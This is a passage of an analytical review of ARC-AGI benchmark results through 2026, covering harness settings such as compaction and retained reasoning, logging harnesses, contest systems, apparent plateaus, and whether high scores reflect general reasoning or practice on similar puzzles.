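In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning records to explain these scores. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and people checked the findings.

Most often, the models identified a key's effect but not its purpose. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another dipped the container in paint. It never combined the two actions into a plan, and scored 0%.

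The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, which is about key combinations, as the arcade game Breakout, and wasted its actions testing rules that didn't apply.

A model could finish a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions despite wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but the model kept clicking on targets until the run ended.

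The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory, often a false one. In ar25, a game of mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but never acted on it, and kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5.5's ordinary runs didn't include its reasoning, so ARC Prize analysed it in a separate mode that asked for fuller descriptions.

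### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, although the GPT-5.6 family had reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's trouble to the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so the limit allowed about 42 boards, while a whole game often takes more than a hundred actions.

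OpenAI changed both settings. Its version kept the model's private reasoning in the conversation and, instead of dropping old messages, used compaction, which condenses a long history into a summary that the model continues from. ChatGPT and Codex use the same two settings. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol no longer had to work out the game again before each move. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

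Forgetting earlier reasoning may explain some of the failures in the spring replays. A model that has lost its reasons for an idea is likely to reconsider it at every turn, as GPT-5.5 did in ar25. Opus 4.7's confident false theories are harder to explain this way.

Memory was only part of GPT-5.6 Sol's problem. Its 38.3% was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester on the same games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, had just made a similar gain without help from the harness, scoring 30.2% in the official test. ARC Prize attributed this result to better logical reasoning. For example, the model translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections.

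The Decoder later described GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% as beating Opus 5, but OpenAI's figure was for the easier public games. Chollet accepted providers using different settings, despite "a potential parity issue", as long as they clearly reported the settings and cost.

### GPT-6 Astra under both harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model retains only the notes it selects. The provider adapter uses the company's own method of managing long conversations. For Astra, the adapter used compaction and preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests, though ARC Prize couldn't read that reasoning.

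| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gain in points | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
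| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The weights were the same in both columns, so none of the adapter's gain came from training on the games. The adapter also contained no strategies for playing them.

Reasoning effort affected scores greatly with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. With effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points above its best score with the standard harness. If Astra wrote no hidden reasoning at that setting, the adapter had none to preserve, so the gain must have come from keeping a better record of the game.

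The adapter also saved money. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter. The 99.9% run still cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, rightly objects to the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because only Astra had the adapter. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, both with the standard harness. But the article's title overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same two settings in OpenAI's own test and reached only 38.3%, on easier games. The harness made a large difference to Astra's score, but it could not have produced 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

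With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understood the rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. It had expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more actions than people.

The score barely reflects this lead because the score for each level is capped. Without the cap, using half as many actions as the baseline would earn 400% for a level.

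By December, results with both harnesses were available for several models. The figures come from Faisal, apart from GPT-6 Astra's and the second one for Claude Fable 5.2:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% | 48 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% | 30 points |
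| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% (presumably) | 17 points |

ARC Prize lists a score of 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but this is too far above the model's standard result to be from the same test. The four models score within three points of one another with adapters but are spread over 31 points with the standard harness, where Fable 5.2 leads. Of the two setups, only the standard harness still separates the best models.

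### A handicap or a fair condition?

OpenAI regards the standard harness as an artificial handicap because it deletes the private messages in which the models think. OpenAI trains its models with these messages kept in the conversation, and its products keep them too, so deleting them puts a model in a situation it wasn't trained for. The human testers, by contrast, could remember what they had been thinking before the last key press.

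ARC Prize replies that its standard interface shows the model everything it needs to solve a game. According to the instructions, the model's whole reply carries over to the next turn, so it can include notes for later turns. The foundation believes that a future system with general intelligence should succeed under these conditions. It also wants to compare companies through a common interface because their own adapters may work differently.

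The foundation has good reason to distrust harnesses built for its games. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build general harnesses with access to only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it. This concern hardly applies to the adapter, which OpenAI had not designed for ARC and which worked on nearly all the hidden games. *ARC-AGI-3* had predicted that companies would build the best general harness ideas into their own services, as they had done with chains of thought.

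OpenAI's reading is more convincing for judging whether Astra can learn unfamiliar games. With the same weights, Astra learned almost all of them, using less computation, once the software stopped deleting its work. The standard score measures the narrower skill of choosing what to write down before forgetting everything else. Astra was already good at this. In the game s5i5, it invented a shorthand in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" recorded an ordered plan for moving coloured mechanisms. But its notes were evidently a poor substitute for the record the adapter kept. Fable 5.2's 81.2% shows that a model can do considerably better under the same restriction.

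### PRO-LONG: searching the full record with code

When a harness uses compaction, the summary may leave out a detail that matters fifty moves later. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a harness that saves every action, the model's stated plan and the resulting board to a text file. The model is a coding agent, so it can search the file with ordinary commands or write Python to analyse it. One agent wrote a simulator of the game s5i5, replayed its recorded actions through it, and corrected a rule where the predicted boards differed from the real ones.

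To measure what the log added, Fox and colleagues compared PRO-LONG with the same coding agents without it. Those agents could still run code and keep their own notes. With a limit of 500 actions per game, the log raised scores on the public games by an average of 18 points across three models. Several versions with GPT-5.5 show where the gain came from:

| Log | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | all | 24.0% |
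| Yes | reading files only | 23.1% |
| Yes | + text search | 27.2% |
| Yes | + Python | 38.3% |
| Yes | + writing and editing files | 41.2% |

A complete log helped the model only slightly until the model could analyse it with Python. After that, deleting the model's own notes after every call made almost no difference, because it could recover what it needed from the log. The agent without the log lost about four points when its notes were deleted.

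The log helped most in games where the current board doesn't reveal the rules. In g50t, for example, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and later levels require several ghosts to reach switches at the right time. In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze at once, GPT-5.5 wrote a model of the game and searched for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. The log added little in cd82, where most of the information is on the screen.

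Even the agent without a log scored far above GPT-5.5's official 0.43%. The public games are easier, but that probably explains only a small part of the difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol's official-harness scores on the two sets were only 5.5 points apart. GPT-5.5 could evidently play many of these games when it had code and a longer memory. But a general coding harness does not guarantee a high score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists 5.2% on the public games for OpenClaw, an agent that has memory and can run code, and 63.1% for another entry, though the two may differ in their models as well as their harnesses.

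PRO-LONG's highest score, 97.4%, came from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with a limit of 2,000 actions per game, and it counts the better of two runs for games that the researchers repeated. A single run of each game scored 94.6%. All these games are public, and two of the models came out after the benchmark did, so those models may have seen material about the games in training. This could inflate the scores, but it can't easily explain the gain from adding the log, because the comparison used the same models. The method also helped in NetHack, an old dungeon game unrelated to ARC. Over five successive games, GPT-5.6's average best progress was 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it.

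ARC Prize also ran Astra with PRO-LONG. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra began with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, because its human testers had no such tools.

### Tufa Labs' contest systems

Contest entrants can't use a company's adapter, but they may build any harness they like. Their systems must run offline on one graphics processor. The most successful team in these contests has been Tufa Labs. Its first system, StochasticGoose, used a small image-recognition network instead of a language model. The network learned by reinforcement which actions would change the screen, then concentrated on those. StochasticGoose won the 2025 preview contest with a score of 12.58%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*.

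In June 2026, the team won the first interim prize of the main contest with the Duck, a harness around Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model. According to ARC Prize, the harness turns the game state into Python variables, and the model writes code in a live session, takes an action, receives the result and continues. The model can view the board as an image, as text or in enlarged sections. To keep the conversation within the model's context window, the harness removes the oldest messages, much as ARC's official harness had done with GPT-5.6 Sol.

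Tufa Labs reported that its model did worse with hand-made tools than when left to improvise. The lab attributed its gains to images and stronger underlying models. Similarly, the third-placed entry included software for proposing several actions and choosing between them, but its best run had all of this switched off. Land had also found that detailed prompts hurt GPT-5.2 on the hardest ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

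Tufa Labs later won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal, who doesn't describe the winning system. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness, though on a different set of hidden games. A system small enough for a single graphics processor could therefore roughly match one of the strongest commercial models, provided that its builders could prepare it for the games and the commercial model was limited to the standard harness.

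## Did the gains stop below human level?

ARC scores twice seemed to stall below human level. At the end of 2024, the contest winners and the best search systems scored between 50% and 60% on ARC-AGI-1, and in mid-2025 no model had reached 10% on ARC-AGI-2. Further work on a fixed model repeatedly stopped raising scores, but new models kept outperforming old ones until scores were close to 100%.

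### More effort on the same model

Greenblatt's experiment with GPT-4o gives the clearest curve for a single model. Each doubling of the number of sampled programs added about three percentage points, and his full method solved 50% of the public tasks he tried with about 8,160 programs per puzzle. If that trend continued, a score of *S* percent would take

*N* = 8,160 × 2^((*S* − 50)/3)

programs per puzzle:

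| Target on ARC-AGI-1 | Doublings | Programs per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (average online worker) | 3.3 | 82,000 |
| 85% (grand prize threshold) | 11.7 | 27 million |
| 98% (strong individual) | 16 | 535 million |

Ten times as much sampling might therefore have brought GPT-4o level with the average worker, but reaching 85% would have taken over 3,000 times as much. The estimate depends heavily on the gain from each doubling of samples, which Greenblatt measured over only a few doublings and without the revision step. Reaching 85% would take 3.5 million programs if each doubling added four points, and 1.5 billion if it added two.

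The gain from each doubling of samples probably shrinks at high scores. OpenAI's o3-preview rose from 75.7% to 87.5% when it went from 6 to 1,024 samples per task, or 1.6 points per doubling. That was enough to pass 85% because it started so close.

A single model's scores also typically level off as its thinking time increases, according to ARC Prize. In June 2025, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* listed o3 at high effort with 60.8% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.50 per task, and o3-pro with 59.3% at $4.16. Some of the extra computation goes to puzzles that don't need it. Chollet and colleagues report that on one easy puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that reasons at greater length, used 138,000.

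ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows the same levelling off in a much stronger model. Raising the effort from high to maximum left Opus 5 at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and lifted it from 88.3% to 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. But of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, Opus 5 missed ten at high effort and six at maximum effort, and only three at both. Many of its failures were on puzzles it solved at the other setting, so more samples and a good way of choosing between them might still have raised its score.

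Fine-tuned systems stopped at lower scores. Test-time training reached at most 58% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 and 24% on those of ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, and another year of work on the 2025 winner's model achieved little. Extra synthetic puzzles helped Li and colleagues but not Nguyen and Trinh. Neither result shows where fine-tuning would level off with good added puzzles.

A flat curve shows only that one method has stopped raising the score. Greenblatt's revision step added 13 points, as much as four or five doublings of plain sampling. Frieder scored about 30 points more than Nguyen and Trinh with the same open model. A team's final score is a lower limit on what its model can do, and for most models nobody has tried very hard to find the upper limit.

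### Each new model scored higher

The next table shows how the leading single models did on the semi-private tasks, with the cost per task in brackets where known. The 2025 figures come mainly from ARC Prize and The Decoder. The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think come from Vahdati and colleagues, and those for June 2026 onwards come from ARC Prize's running list of results.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Human bar passed |
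|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | o3-preview | 75.7% ($200) | – | average participant, ARC-AGI-1 |
| May 2025 | o3, medium effort | 53% | 3% | |
| June 2025 | o3, high effort | 60.8% ($0.50) | 6.5% ($0.83) | |
| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 35.7% ($1.25) | 8.6% ($1.93) | |
| Aug 2025 | Grok 4 | 68% ($1) | 16% ($2–4) | |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% ($11.64) | 54.2% | average participant, ARC-AGI-2 |
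| Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% ($7.17) | 84.6% ($13.62) | |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | strong individual, ARC-AGI-1 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | |

The dates in the last column depend on the human score used for comparison. The average participant solved about half of the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and GPT-5.2 Pro passed that score in December 2025. If the comparison is instead the 60% that ARC Prize published at launch, the date is February 2026. On ARC-AGI-1, Fable 5's 98.5% is level with the 97% and 98% scored by two testers, since the model took a different set of 100 tasks and a one-point difference is well within chance. Nobody has measured a strong individual on ARC-AGI-2, so it is unknown whether such a person would score above or below 95.8%.

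Scores rose more slowly in the second half of 2026, but there was little left to gain. The leading model's failure rate on ARC-AGI-2 fell from 10.8% in June to 4.2% in November. Small differences in the table, such as the one-task difference between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-2, are not meaningful by themselves because ARC Prize runs each test only once.

Some of this progress could have come from spending more on extra samples or longer thinking, but ARC-AGI-2 scores also rose at a roughly constant price. For about $2 per task, Claude Opus 4 scored 8.6% in June 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% that November, and GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% in December. These results don't support the argument Vahdati and colleagues made in early 2026 that frontier models closed the gap between the two versions only by spending orders of magnitude more.

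On ARC-AGI-1, the price of a similar score fell about 26,000-fold. The expensive run of o3-preview scored 87.5% at an estimated $4,500 per task, and a year later Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.7% at 17 cents per task. Vahdati and colleagues attribute a similar but smaller fall, from o3-preview to GPT-5.2 Pro, mostly to drawing fewer samples per task. That is true, but GPT-5.2 Pro could draw fewer because it was right more often.

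Adaptation made a given score possible weeks or months earlier, at ten or twenty times the price. In early December 2025, Poetiq's loop around Gemini 3 Pro held the best verified score on ARC-AGI-2. On 11 December OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which came within about a point of that score at a sixteenth of the cost. Poetiq then put GPT-5.2 into its loop and, according to The Decoder, reported 75%, though not on the semi-private tasks. Land's system reached 72.9% on those tasks. By the end of February, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 68.8% for $3.64, less than a tenth of what Land's system cost, and Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed both adapted systems.

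### Why each new version looked like a plateau

In its June 2025 review, ARC Prize called ARC-AGI-2 "completely unsolved". Every major lab's models had failed it, which ARC Prize took as a strong sign that they shared the same limitations and that progress needed new ideas. The best score was 8.6% at the time and about 54% six months later. The labs don't publish what they changed, so new ideas may well have contributed, but from outside the newer systems looked like the same kind of reasoning model.

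Vahdati and colleagues made a more detailed case that current systems lacked something basic. They surveyed 82 approaches and found that scores fell by a factor of about 2.5 to 3 from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, whether a system searched for programs, used a neural network or combined the two. By their count, the average puzzle took 1.3 steps in ARC-AGI-1 and 2.7 in ARC-AGI-2, while the format and the kind of prior knowledge needed stayed the same. They concluded that current systems can't combine operations the way people do.

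A rough calculation tests this. Suppose a model gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the others. Its score on ARC-AGI-2 should then be its score on ARC-AGI-1 raised to the power 2.7/1.3, which is close to squaring it. These are the results for five models of 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2, expected | ARC-AGI-2, actual | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 97% | 95.8% | 1.03-fold |
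| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 86% | 68.8% | 1.4-fold |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 87.5% | 76% | 42.4% | 2.1-fold |
| Beam 1.0 (Reflection) | 74.0% | 54% | 23.5% | 3.1-fold |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 53.5% | 27% | 10.3% | 5.2-fold |

The drop shrinks as models get better, as it would if longer puzzles simply gave a model more chances to make a mistake. A factor of 2.5 to 3 describes mid-strength systems, as most were in 2025. Vahdati and colleagues' own figures ranged from a 12% drop for Gemini 3 Deep Think to an 87% drop for the small network HRM, and they acknowledged that frontier models were closing the gap.

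All five models also scored lower than the calculation predicts, most by a wide margin, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation. The larger grids and context-dependent rules of ARC-AGI-2 probably account for some of the shortfall.

Low first scores are also part of the design. Chollet and colleagues built ARC-AGI-2 to resist the brute-force search that had worked on much of ARC-AGI-1. The foundation says it repeatedly watches what AI learns to do, then looks for tasks that are still easy for people but hard for AI. Scores on a test made this way will start near zero even when models are improving quickly, so they are weak evidence of whether progress has stopped. The speed at which they then rise is better evidence. AI took five years to pass the average participant on ARC-AGI-1 and nine months on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, a model went from 0.5% to nearly full marks within six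 months, though with a more generous harness.

By January 2026, Chollet and colleagues had changed their assessment, writing that engineering was now the main obstacle to reaching the 85% needed for the grand prize on the first two versions of ARC, and that only the efficiency gap still required new science. Four teams then passed 85% in the contest in December, which supported the claim about engineering, though they also had better open models to work with.

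### The ceiling at 98.5%

Ten entries on ARC Prize's list between June and November 2026 share the top ARC-AGI-1 score of 98.5%. They come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and their ARC-AGI-2 scores range from 89.2% to 95.8%, so the models are not equally good.

The semi-private set has 100 tasks, so each of these models missed one and a half. The half presumably comes from a task with two test inputs where the model got only one right. The models are almost certainly failing the same one or two tasks, because chance would rarely produce such uniform results. If every model had an independent 1.5% chance of failing each task, about 22% of runs would be perfect and the rest would be spread over several points.

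Those tasks may be faulty. The best evidence comes from *Public eval set*, in which the GitHub user malcolmsharpe (2024) reported solving all 400 public evaluation tasks by hand in the summer of 2024, sometimes after several tries. About 7% of the tasks had some error or ambiguity. Most of these flaws were harmless, such as a few stray cells in a demonstration, and a solver with two attempts can often cover both readings of an ambiguous task. In five tasks, the official answer seemed to be wrong, which would cap an otherwise perfect solver at 98.8%.

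That is very close to 98.5%, but the match could be a coincidence. The semi-private tasks are different, and another user got three of the five disputed tasks right on the first attempt a few weeks later, probably because somebody had corrected them. ARC Prize has published its own human results only for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, so outsiders can't check whether anyone has solved the ARC-AGI-1 tasks that models fail. Those tasks may be sound puzzles that are hard for every current model. The public set is easier to check because ARC Prize publishes the models' answers. Claude Opus 5 failed four of those 400 tasks at both effort levels, and someone could compare these four with the known errors.

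Faulty tasks are less likely to explain the remaining failures on ARC-AGI-2. At least two people solved each task in its evaluation sets within two attempts, including the five or so that GPT-6.2 still misses.

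## Do high scores show general reasoning or preparation for the test?

A model that scores 98% on ARC-AGI-1 may be good at working out unfamiliar rules. It may also have trained on so many similar puzzles that few of the rules are unfamiliar. Frontier models' training data almost certainly included some ARC material, so the dispute is about how much that material contributed to their scores.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which training can spoil a test. In test-data contamination, the training data contain the test questions or near copies, so the model can recall the answers. In task contamination, the training data contain other questions of the same type. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may still have to reason through the fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 can probably solve the next by routine. ARC's hidden sets largely stop models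 from recalling answers but protect much less against training on thousands of similar puzzles.

At least three experiments could help to separate the two explanations:

| Experiment | If the model reasons in general | If it relies on practice |
|---|---|---|
| Write the same puzzles in unfamiliar symbols | about the same score | a lower score |
| Write new rules that people find equally hard | about the same score | a lower score, especially on unusual rules |
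| Train the same model with and without ARC-like puzzles | similar scores | a high score only with the puzzles |

Outside researchers have tried versions of the first two. Only a developer could run the third on a frontier model.

### ARC's colours in a model's reasoning

ARC Prize's test prompt presents grids as numbers and mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet when ARC Prize (2025) tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC assigns these colours to these numbers, so the model must have recognised the format from the arrays alone.

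This is good evidence that ARC material was in the training data, but weak evidence that this material raised the score. The public tasks have been on GitHub since 2019, and a model could learn the colour scheme from code and discussions there, but knowing that 3 is green doesn't reveal a puzzle's rule.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could beat a hidden test set without seeing it. A model invents ARC-like puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked, then repeats the cycle. After millions of puzzles, most hidden tasks would resemble something from training. The foundation believes that frontier models have had such dense practice on the first two versions of ARC, "either incidentally or intentionally", but Chollet and colleagues say they can't quantify how much it helped. Nguyen and Trinh, however, got no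 benefit from 95,993 mass-produced puzzles.

This suspicion reflects a broader view that a model can reason only as well as it knows the domain. According to ARC Prize, current systems can reliably automate a type of task if the underlying model knows enough about it and the answers can be checked. It argues that people can reason well without such knowledge. Its evidence includes the models' success in mathematics and programming contests in 2025. But a general ability to reason might also appear first in fields with checkable answers, because developers can train it there.

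Failures in unfamiliar domains would be more informative. Models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out, which looked like such a failure. But missing knowledge was at most part of the problem, because GPT-5.5 did far better when it had a full record of each game and code to search it.

### The same puzzles in other symbols

A group including Melanie Mitchell at the Santa Fe Institute tested whether a model depends on ARC's usual format. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, replaced the ten digits with symbols such as !, ? and &, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. These are GPT-5.2's average scores over two runs at medium effort:

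| Public evaluation tasks | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 79.0% | 65.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 23.0% | 15.1% |

Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC tasks has overfitted the model to the digits. That may be right, but punctuation marks might be harder than digits even for a model that had never seen ARC, because the marks have other uses in text and code and a tokenizer may merge neighbouring ones. Shuffling the digits among themselves would be a cleaner test.

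GPT-5.2 also kept more than 80% of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so most of its skill did not depend on the digits. That skill could still have come from practice, because a model that has learned many rules in one notation can probably apply some of them in another.

### mvakde's argument about post-training

The developer mvakde, whose small transformer scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1, attributes the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores to post-training. According to the draft post *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in just 70 cents*, reasoning models kept improving on ARC-AGI-2 while base models were "stuck at single digits". mvakde suspects that the scores depend largely on the amount of synthetic ARC data in post-training, and concludes that models are learning to solve ARC puzzles rather than to reason in general. mvakde argues that if models had learned general reasoning, those that did well on ARC-AGI-1 would also have done well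 on ARC-AGI-2 when it came out.

The claim about base models was at least plausible in March 2026, when *ARC-AGI-3* reported that the newest ones still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1. The claim is harder to check for the strongest models of late 2026, because they are reasoning models and switching off their reasoning doesn't undo their training.

The evidence therefore supports mvakde's view that post-training drives the scores, but post-training includes much more than ARC puzzles. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, seems to have gained some skill at ARC from training on other subjects. However, it scored 14% on ARC-AGI-1, far below 98%, and ARC-like data could explain much of that gap.

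The comparison between the two versions is now much weaker evidence, because the leading models' scores on one are within about three points of their scores on the other. mvakde could reply that developers have since trained on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2, whose public tasks have been available since its release.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A correct grid doesn't show which rule the model used, so in their main experiment Beger and colleagues asked models for the rule as well as the grid. They used ConceptARC, a collection of simple ARC-style puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Its creators, Moskvichev and colleagues, had warned in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) that a solver can get one answer right without understanding the concept behind it.

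The researchers sorted the rules into intended ones, unintended ones that still fit the demonstrations, and wrong ones. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the least frequent values, sort them by number and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer only because of the numbers that happened to represent the colours.

| | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
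|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% |
| People | 73.0% | 7% |

The models received the puzzles as text and could run Python. People saw coloured pictures with no numbers to sort, and nobody has tested whether they would take the same shortcuts with digits. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids. In the unlikely case that all of those were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%.

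When the models were given images instead, o3 produced 29.2% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. A grid score can therefore also understate how often a model finds the intended rule.

These results suggest that the models of 2025 found less humanlike rules than people did, but not that they had trained heavily on ARC. A model trained on recoloured copies of ARC puzzles should have learned that the order of the colour numbers is arbitrary, so sorting colours by number looks more like a mistake by a model with little training on ARC.

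### One puzzle, ten test inputs

The more often an unintended rule fails on new grids, the more harm it does. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ConceptARC at Scale* by generating 1,600 new puzzles, each with three demonstrations and ten test inputs. The best of the eight open reasoning models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test inputs. It solved at least one input for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%.

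If the model had either fully understood each puzzle or failed it completely, it would have solved all ten inputs for about 63% of the puzzles. If its mistakes had been spread at random, the figure would have been 0.635¹⁰, or about 1%. The actual figure was 23%, which suggests that the model often had a rule that worked on only some grids, or applied a correct rule unreliably. Faulty puzzles can't explain most of the failures, because for 69% of the puzzles at least one model solved each of the ten inputs.

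Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small image network, a version of Vision ARC, from scratch on the demonstrations. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it solved all ten inputs for only 2% of the puzzles, but with 24 it did so for 58%, more than any of the reasoning models. This network is not a general reasoner, so enough practice on each rule can produce high and consistent scores without general reasoning.

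The researchers also looked inside the models. They compared a reference puzzle with two others, one requiring the same kind of operation, such as recolouring, and one requiring a different kind. In a middle layer of Qwen3.5-27B, the representation of the puzzle with the same operation was closer to that of the reference 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was still 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. The model therefore seems to represent operations abstractly, though it is unknown whether it uses these representations to find answers. Grouping puzzles by operation doesn't guarantee skill at solving them, since the small image network grouped them even more clearly, at 86%, but solved only 18% of the test inputs.

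### Success on new puzzles and games

The hidden sets, which defenders of the scores cite, are only partial evidence of general reasoning on the first two versions of ARC, because the hidden tasks come from the same kind of collection as the public ones. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation designed the hidden games to be unlike the public ones. To check that games were distinct, it also tested whether a single program could solve two of them while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

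GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on the semi-private games is therefore hard to explain by memorization of the 25 public games. Practice on similar, generated games could still have contributed, and the foundation counts that as a form of overfitting.

In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) needed puzzles that no model had seen so they could verify entries to a new benchmark. They had agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 write 98 rules in the style of ARC-AGI-1, and dropped six that matched existing public tasks. Opus 5.5 then solved 360 of 368 instances (98%) of the remaining rules, giving one answer to each. It scored about the same on 50 public tasks. It also solved 450 of 464 instances of new rules modelled on ARC-AGI-2, and all 112 levels it played across 28 new games, although it could ask for demonstrations in the games.

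Opus 5.5 may have found these puzzles easy because it had written them. Models that had no part in the writing provide a check:

| Model | New rules | Public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, high effort | 67.7% | 62.5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 29.2% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.9% | 8.5% |

If a model had memorised the public tasks, it should have done much better on them than on tasks with the new rules, but none did. However, no person has tried the new rules, so they may be easier than ARC's. A model that knows ARC also wrote them all, and they may resemble the puzzles in a developer's synthetic data. The experiment is good evidence that the models hadn't memorised the public tasks, but it can't rule out that they were trained on similar generated ones.

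Mondorf and colleagues found that their eight models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC, public since 2023, but only 31% on a new set of puzzles. Some of the drop may be due to contamination, but the new puzzles may also be harder. Counting tasks, for example, use a more complicated output than the originals. Puzzles written by people and matched in difficulty by human testing would give a clearer result than either study.

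### People practise too

Another reply is that people have also had practice before they take the test. They have spent years handling objects and playing games, and ARC's designers rely on the core knowledge people gain this way. Patel made a similar point in 2024 about pupils who drill for mathematics tests.

This experience is much less specific than training on ARC-like grids. In the ARC-AGI-2 human study, even self-reported skill at puzzles didn't clearly predict performance, so people apparently didn't need practice on similar tasks.

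A model that can solve nearly any new ARC puzzle has a real ability, even if it gained that ability through practice. But practice makes a high ARC score weaker evidence that the model will do well on other unfamiliar problems.

### Learning from a stream of tasks

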